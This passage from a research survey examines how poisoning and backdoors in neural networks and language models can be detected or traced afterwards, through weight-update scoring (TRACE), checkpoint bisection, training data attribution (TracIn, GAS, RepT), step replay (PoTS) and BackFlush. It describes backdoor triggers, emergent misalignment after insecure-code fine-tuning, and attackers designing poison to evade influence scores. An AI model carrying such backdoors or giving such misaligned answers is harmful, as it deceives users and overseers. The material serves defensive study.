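The growth law depends mainly on the assumption about the poison, because $\gamma$ comes directly from the power law that Halder and colleagues assume for the poison's influence. The growth law therefore mostly restates this assumption in terms of time and predicts little that is new. Halder and colleagues call their account a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that experiments haven't yet confirmed several of its assumptions.

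They developed the theory to explain the damage poison does to a model's performance on clean text. If the trained model depended smoothly on the poisoning rate and had reached the best possible clean loss, halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Instead, the damage they measured scaled with a non-integer power of the rate, which they attribute to the flat directions.

The same power may not apply at very low poisoning rates. Halder and colleagues studied a simpler regression model that they can solve exactly. In one version, cutting the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 when data is plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 when some weights are learned from few examples. They suspect that language models could show a similar change at very low rates, which are the rates backdoor attacks use.

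The theory can't show whether backdoors form gradually, because it assumes the network is in a single quadratic bowl. A network there can't switch between two solutions, so the assumption rules out a phase transition. The theory also covers only the clean loss, not the attack success rate (ASR), which could still jump while the weights separate smoothly from those of a clean run. And a defender can't measure that separation without a clean copy of the run.

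### Comparing a model with reference runs

TRACE, the method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, replaces the clean copy with a set of reference runs. It was designed to detect harmful fine-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not they contain a trigger. The auditor needs the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but doesn't need the training data or have to run the model.

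The auditor first fine-tunes the original model many times on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the update from each run. TRACE averages the updates from the compliant runs into a harmful reference $C$. It averages the other two kinds, with equal weight, into a non-harmful reference $N$. It then looks for the mixture of $C$ and $N$ that comes closest to the unknown model's update $U$:

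$$U \approx aC + bN, \qquad a, b \ge 0, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose the model has only two weights, with $C = (3, 1)$, $N = (1, 3)$ and $U = (5, 7)$. The best fit is $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the score is 0.33. An update in the same direction but twice as large, $(10, 14)$, gets the same score, so the score does not just measure how much the weights have changed.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on sets of 100 examples, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100% across 760 runs. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the TRACE score was at least 0.986 for every model, where 1 means a perfect ordering. As a control, they kept the harmful requests but replaced the compliant answers with refusals. The scores stayed much lower, so the score depends on what the model learns to do with harmful requests and not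 just on their presence.

TRACE also worked when only a small share of the data was harmful. The table gives its AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| Harmful share | Against ordinary fine-tuning | Against the same requests with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the size of the update alone distinguished these runs from ordinary fine-tuning with an AUROC of only 0.605. A 1% share means a single harmful example, but the model trained on it about 16 times because each run had 100 steps with batches of 16.

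The researchers also varied the size of the dataset and concluded that the score follows the harmful share more closely than the number of harmful examples. Because of these repeats, however, the test can't distinguish the share from the number of harmful examples processed. Every run had the same 100 steps, so with a harmful share of 20%, the model processed about 320 harmful examples, counting repeats, whether the dataset held 10 different ones or 40. The finding may therefore be compatible with the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned documents mattered and their share hardly did.

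The "continuous trace" in the title also mainly describes a pattern across runs. The score rises smoothly from runs with little harmful data to runs with a lot, but this doesn't show that it rises smoothly during a single run. The researchers do have some evidence about change over time, from five checkpoints saved between steps 10 and 200 in each of 60 runs. At each checkpoint, they measured how often four standard attacks got the model to answer harmful requests. Across all the checkpoints, the rank correlation between the score and this success rate was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. Within single runs, the median correlation was only 0.52, and 14 of the 60 runs showed no positive relationship. TRACE is much better at ranking finished models than at identifying when a change happened within one run.

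Training for whole runs at half or 2.5 times the usual learning rate shifted the scores but left their order almost unchanged. The method can still rank models trained at a new rate, but a fixed cut-off could fail. A cumulative-sum test on the score might also raise a false alarm when the learning rate changes partway through a run.

### What an AUROC below chance means

TRACE did much worse on backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models to give toxic answers to prompts containing the nonsense word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When half the data was poisoned, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time, while at most 0.5% of ordinary prompts got a toxic answer. But TRACE's AUROC across all poisoning rates was 0.232.

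An AUROC of 0.232 means that the clean model scored as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about 77% of pairs. Chance would give 0.5, so the score does contain information, but its order is reversed. A defender who treated low scores as suspicious would have had an AUROC of 0.768.

On average, reversing the score would even have done slightly better than the researchers' own remedy of adding 24 backdoored reference runs per model, which gave 0.721:

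| Model | Original score | Original score, reversed | With backdoor references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| Mistral | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Qwen | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.990 |
| OLMo | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0.563 |

A defender couldn't have known in advance to reverse the score, because harmful fine-tuning raises it, this backdoor lowered it, and another backdoor might do either. Treating both very high and very low scores as suspicious would cover both cases but cause more false alarms. The values in the table are also rough, since each model had only five clean runs.

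The reversal seems to get stronger as the poisoning rate rises. The original score had an AUROC of 0.250 at rates up to 5%, 0.062 at 10%, and 0.000 at 25% and 50%, where every clean model received a more suspicious score than every backdoored one. These values may describe only OLMo, because their average of 0.135 matches the figure for that model, while the four-model mean is 0.232.

The repair also required detailed prior knowledge of the backdoor. The reference runs used the same trigger and toxic answers as the test runs, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such runs. Even with eight reference runs, the AUROC rose to only about 0.35.

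The behaviour in this test depended steeply on the poisoning rate. The backdoor mostly failed at 1%, but worked on two of the models by 2% and took hold more clearly on the other two by 5%. This steep change in behaviour didn't come with an equally clear change in the weights, at least as TRACE measures them. With the backdoor references, the detection AUROC was 0.625 at 1%, 0.750 at 5% and 0.625 again at 10%.

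### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment, a related harmful behaviour, appears suddenly. The term means broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This behaviour needs no trigger, so researchers can measure it at any checkpoint, which they can't do with an unknown backdoor.

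Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much smaller set-up. They reported a sharp transition from good to bad behaviour, along with a spike in the gradient norm and an abrupt turn in the direction the weights were moving. If such signs were reliable, a developer could look for them without knowing what the model was learning.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce these signs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. They used Turner and colleagues' dataset of risky financial advice and had another model write a safe answer to each of its 6,000 questions. They froze the original weights and trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters, one with rank 1, the smallest possible, as in the earlier work, and one with rank 32, which could learn more complicated changes.

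The paper found no clear spike in the gradient norm when the model started to misbehave. It calls one spike near step 200 spurious, and the others came when the researchers switched datasets.

To look for a turn, they compared the adapter's weights $v$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

If the weights move in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. $c_t$ also jumped near step 200 during the first round of training on risky advice. In the later rounds it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was learning safe or risky advice. Rao and colleagues saw no match between the jump near step 200 and the rate of misaligned answers.

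Their evidence against a transition is weaker than it appears. They compare the jump in direction, which comes from the rank-1 adapter, with misalignment rates that, according to the captions, come from the rank-32 adapter. The gradient norms they plot also come from the rank-32 adapter. A larger adapter may spread the same change over more weights and so hide a spike that would be visible in a smaller one. They also tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint. If this refers to the saved checkpoints, which were five steps apart, the tests were 125 steps apart and could easily have missed exactly when the behaviour changed.

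The two studies don't clearly disagree about the behaviour itself. Rao and colleagues also saw the misalignment rate rise sharply soon after training on risky advice began. However, they used the earlier work's measure, which could make a gradual change look sudden. At each tested checkpoint, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

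Suppose the alignment scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, and their mean falls steadily from 90 to 30. The misalignment rate, which is the share of answers below the cut-off, is still only 2% when the mean reaches 60, halfway through the decline. It then rises to 16% at a mean of 45 and 50% at a mean of 30.

The training data produced another misleading result. In the first experiments, about 40 safe examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could make the model misbehave again, so the apparently lasting change was largely an effect of answer length.

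A fairer test would repeat the rank-1 run with several random seeds. At every saved checkpoint, it would record the gradient norm, the direction of movement and a continuous measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model gives to a fixed set of harmful answers. But even if this confirmed a transition in the rank-1 adapter, a developer using a larger adapter couldn't count on seeing a spike, because Rao and colleagues found no clear one at rank 32.

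## Can the poisoned data or training step be found afterwards?

A developer may learn about a backdoor only after training, for example when a user reports a strange output. The developer then wants to know when the network learned the backdoor and which data caused it. This is easiest if the developer knows the trigger and kept the checkpoints.

### Searching the checkpoints

Suppose a training run left 1,000 checkpoints, and the trigger works at the last one but not at the first. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at every checkpoint would take 1,000 tests, but bisection needs only about ten. The developer tests checkpoint 500 first. If the trigger works there, the network had already learned the backdoor, so the next test is at checkpoint 250. Otherwise, the next test is at 750. Each test halves the remaining range until two neighbouring checkpoints are left, one where the trigger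 fails and one where it works.

Bisection assumes that the backdoor stays once the network has learned it, but clean training can gradually remove it. Suppose the trigger starts working at checkpoint 200, stops at 400, and starts again at 800 after the network trains on more poisoned data. The developer tests checkpoint 500, finds no backdoor, and searches the later half, ending at 800. The developer would then wrongly conclude that no earlier checkpoint had the backdoor.

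If the backdoor has faded by the last checkpoint, bisection can't start. The developer could first test every 50th checkpoint, which takes 20 tests and finds any backdoor that worked for at least 50 checkpoints in a row. About six more tests would then narrow down when it appeared.

Gradual growth causes a different problem, because the checkpoint that bisection finds then depends on the cut-off. If the ASR rises steadily from 0% at checkpoint 300 to 100% at checkpoint 700, bisection gives checkpoint 340 with a cut-off of 10% and 660 with a cut-off of 90%. The tests are also noisy. With 300 prompts, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is as much as the true ASR changes over 12 checkpoints.

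Correctly identifying when a backdoor began to work may not lead to the poisoned documents. In the 13B model that Souly and colleagues trained, the trigger began to work only after the model had processed well over 100 of the 250 poisoned documents. With 1,000 checkpoints, about 260,000 documents would separate consecutive checkpoints, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. If the 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the interval that bisection finds has a 78% chance of containing none of them.

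### From a bad output back to the data

A developer who doesn't know the trigger may still have an example of a bad output, such as a photograph of a dog that the network labeled "airplane". Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to such an output. One method, TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020), does this by tracking the loss on the bad output during training. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to "airplane", so the loss falls as the mistake becomes more likely.

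When the network trains on an example with gradient $g$, its weights move by $-\eta g$. If the loss on the bad output has gradient $h$, this step changes that loss by approximately $-\eta\, g\cdot h$. The dot product $g \cdot h$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. When it is positive, training on the example made the mistake more likely. Adding this up over the saved checkpoints gives the example's influence:

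$$\text{influence} = \sum_t \eta_t \; g_t \cdot h_t$$

The full formula also divides by the batch size, which doesn't affect the ranking if the batch size stays the same. This version scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not the network trained on it around that time.

Suppose the network has two weights and the developer kept two checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
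|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient of the bad output | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Gradient of a poisoned image | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.06, 0.08) |
| Gradient of a difficult clean image | (10, 0) | (4, −3) |

The poisoned image's influence is 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50, and the clean image's is 0.1 × 30 + 0.05 × 0 = 3. The clean image therefore ranks far above the poisoned one, even though the poisoned image's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the bad output's gradient at both checkpoints.

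### Why large gradients distort the ranking

The clean image ranks higher only because its gradients are longer. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that this happens in real networks too. An example's gradient usually shrinks along with its loss. In the logistic toy model, it is proportional to the residual $1-p$, which is 500 times smaller at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.5$. Plain influence therefore gives little weight to examples that the network has learned well, including the fast-learned, low-loss poison that Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for.

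They demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes in 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing methods they tried consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training images. The losses on the zeros were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than those on the photographs.

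One of the four methods, influence functions, estimates how the loss on an output would change if the developer removed a training example. It uses only the final weights, and it ranked photographs of frogs highest. The methods that used weights from several points in training did better, probably because they included weights from before the network had learned the zeros.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length:

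$$\text{GAS} = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{g_t \cdot h_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, the poisoned image now scores 0.15 and the clean one 0.06, which reverses their order.

The researchers then tested GAS on four published attacks. Two were backdoors, and the other two had no trigger and made the model misclassify one particular input. For each attack, they started from one known bad output, deleted the training examples with unusually high scores, and retrained the model. They repeated this until the model no longer made that mistake.

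| Attack | Poisoned share | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in photographs | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned film reviews, no trigger | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoned photographs, no trigger | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the film-review test, GAS found nearly all of the 50 poisoned texts and deleted about 13 clean ones, a precision of roughly 80%. Telltale's precision was 7% at a similar poisoning rate, but it was tested on a different task and had no bad output to start from.

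The chosen mistake always disappeared, because the procedure runs until it does. Other inputs containing the trigger are therefore a better test. The attack success rate on these fell from 100% to 4.7% for spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for photographs.

A developer who suspects an attack but has no confirmed bad output can use an extension called FIT. It computes the influence of every training example on each of many test inputs, then looks for inputs that an unusual number of examples influence very strongly. FIT identified the attacked inputs almost perfectly for three of the attacks and fairly well for the poisoned photographs. The tested inputs must still include a triggered one, for example from a log of requests to the model.

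Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to work poorly when there are very few poisoned examples, or so many (say, 10% of the data) that they no longer stand out. But ABL has worked best at around 10%. An attacker could also design poison to have low influence scores. When the researchers tried this with the poisoned photographs, the area under GAS's precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect ranking. However, they had to approximate the influence scores, so a better-equipped attacker might lower the area further.

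### Attribution in language models

Finding the data behind a bad output seems harder in large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on data of which about 5% was poisoned. The backdoors worked at least 99% of the time. But on average, only 2.5% to 6% of the ten training examples that TracIn ranked highest for a bad output were poisoned, about what random selection would give.

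Their own method, RepT, uses the model's internal representations instead of gradients with respect to the weights. For each example, it records the representation at the end of the prompt and how that representation would have to change to make the start of the answer more likely. It then ranks training examples by how closely these two records match those of the bad output. For all three models, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned.

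This is an excellent result for finding poison, but it doesn't prove that RepT measures influence. A prompt and a training example that share a trigger may have similar representations even if the example didn't help teach the backdoor. RepT might therefore also flag harmless examples that contain the trigger phrase.

The result can also depend on how the developer measures the bad behaviour. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), gradient similarity found backdoor examples with an AUROC of 0.447, slightly worse than chance, when it used the loss on the model's whole response. The AUROC was 0.728 when it used the margin by which the model preferred an answer. A long response contains many words unrelated to the backdoor, and their gradients may outweigh those of the few words that are related.

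Gradients can even link training data to bad outputs on other subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The gradients of the insecure examples were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Half of the examples were insecure, but if insecure code were rare, even an AUROC of 0.865 would give low precision.

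To reduce the computation and storage needed, Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and store them in compressed form. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. If each pretraining document took as long as one of these examples, the same hardware would need about 11.5 days to process 260 million documents for one checkpoint, and about 230 days to add up influence over 20 checkpoints.

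### An example's influence can change sign

Adding up influence over training can also hide important changes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the same example can help a network learn something at one stage and hinder it at another. Their method, which comes from singular learning theory, samples weights near a checkpoint, as for the local learning coefficient (LLC), and records the losses on two examples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other, and if they tend to move in opposite directions, it should raise it.

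The first test used a small network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. At first, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the dog example made it harder to learn about the sparrow.

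Lee and colleagues confirmed the changes by retraining the network without one example and comparing the losses throughout training. They also removed the dog example for only short periods, and this affected the network's loss for the cat most at the times when their measure had predicted the strongest influence.

Influence scores of +0.4 at one checkpoint and −0.4 at another cancel out when summed. The total might correctly describe the example's overall effect, but a developer who saw only the total would miss its role at both stages. Keeping a separate score for each checkpoint avoids this with almost no overhead.

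The theory also predicts that influence may peak when a network switches from one solution to another. If the Bayesian learner gives the new solution a probability of $\pi$, the switch adds this term to the covariance of the losses on examples $i$ and $j$:

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions in their expected loss on example $i$. Suppose the switch is to a backdoored solution that lowers the loss on a poisoned example by 4 and on the bad output by 5. The extra term is 5 when the two solutions are equally probable, but only 1.8 when one of them has a probability of 90%. It is always zero for a clean example that both solutions fit equally well. Poisoned examples would therefore stand out most during the switch.

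Nobody has shown that this method works for a backdoor, and it depends on the network switching between two distinct solutions. Lee and colleagues have some evidence from Pythia language models, where the influence of repeated text patterns on one another grew as the models formed induction heads, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. These results are averages over whole classes of tokens, so they don't show that the method could pick out a few hundred poisoned documents.

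### Replaying a training step

An auditor who doubts a trainer's account of the training data can use the audit in *PoTS*, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, which repeats part of a training step. The trainer hands over the weights before and after the step, along with the batch of data, the optimizer settings, the random seeds and details of the hardware. The auditor then does the following:

1. Load the weights from before the step and freeze all but the last layer or layers.
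2. Run the step on the declared batch, updating only the layers that aren't frozen.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's weights for those layers.
4. Reject the step if the distance is above a threshold.

Freezing the earlier layers doesn't change the last layer's update in a single step, because the trainer and the auditor compute that gradient from the same starting weights. If the trainer was honest, their results should differ only by small numerical errors. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, so the results diverge even if the trainer was honest. The check therefore works best one step at a time.

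The tests of PoTS used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned 10% to 75% of it so that the model would refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. The detection limits of 10% poison for most models and 50% for Llama-3.2-1B are for an auditor who checks only the last layer. Checking up to five more layers made the poison easier to detect, particularly in Llama.

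The paper gives these results as ratios of a dishonest trainer's distance to an honest trainer's. It doesn't report what share of poisoned steps the auditor would reject or how many honest steps the auditor would reject by mistake. The threshold is a quantile of the distances between honest runs, so the auditor has to accept some false alarms. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, the auditor will reject about 100 honest steps in a run of 10,000.

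The poisoned shares are also high for a backdoor that is meant to stay hidden. With 25% poison, the models with the refusal backdoor refused 69% to 88% of requests with the trigger, but also 15% to 46% of requests without it. Ordinary testing would probably have revealed the problem. PoTS would be more useful if it could reliably detect poisoned shares well below 10%.

Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time the step itself took, so checking every step could add about a third to the training time. An auditor can also check steps at random. If the trainer poisons 40 steps and the auditor checks 5% of all steps, the auditor has an 87% chance of checking at least one poisoned step. The trainer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will choose, and must keep the weights from before and after each one.

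A trainer might also run extra poisoned steps without reporting them. In the tests, three unreported steps produced a distance more than three times as large as a single poisoned step did. The check can detect extra steps whether or not their data is poisoned, because even steps on clean data would change the weights.

For the same reason, PoTS can't detect poison in the declared data. If an attacker plants documents on a website and an honest trainer includes them in the training set, the auditor replays the step with the same poisoned documents and gets the same weights. All 2,500 patched images in the running CIFAR-10 example would pass the audit. PoTS can expose a dishonest trainer, but finding poison that the trainer doesn't know about requires examining the data. A verified record could still help, since attribution methods depend on a list of the examples the trainer used.

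PoTS also requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it is poorly suited to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. The researchers have not yet tested it on large models or on pretraining.

### Planting a test backdoor

Someone who has only the finished model can't replay its training, but can observe how it reacts to more training. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily than a clean model does. The tester makes up new triggers, pairs them with unwanted answers, and measures the average loss of the suspect model and of a clean baseline model on these examples. The rule flags the suspect if

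$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. If the clean model has a loss of 5.0, the suspect has 4.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the rule flags the suspect. It therefore compares how well the two models fit the new backdoor before training on it, rather than how fast they learn it.

The evidence comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in one copy, then trained that copy and a clean one on another backdoor for 400 steps. The backdoored copy started with a clearly lower loss, but the difference largely disappeared within 20 steps. The initial gap was about the same whether the model already had one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues don't report how often the rule would miss a backdoored model or flag a clean one.

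The test may also have been too easy. The planted backdoors and the test backdoor came from two parts of the same set of synthetic examples. The backdoored copy might have had a lower loss only because it had already been trained on similar answers, such as hateful statements or false news. A useful control would be a model trained on the same kinds of answers without triggers. If that model showed the same gap, the rule would be detecting earlier training on similar answers rather than a backdoor.

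The need for a clean baseline is another obstacle. Rachapudi and colleagues criticise other defences for needing clean reference models, but their detection rule needs one too. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a trusted public model, the tester can use the original as the baseline. But harmless fine-tuning can also lower the loss on the test examples, and the rule can't distinguish that drop from one caused by a backdoor. If a company trained the model from scratch, there may be no clean version to use.

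BackFlush tests whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the poisoned data. If its detection rule proved reliable, a developer who didn't know the trigger could run it on about ten checkpoints to find by bisection when the backdoor appeared. But a half-trained model and a finished one can have very different losses on the same text, so each checkpoint would need a baseline from the same stage of a clean run. A developer who hasn't found the poisoned data can't produce that baseline.
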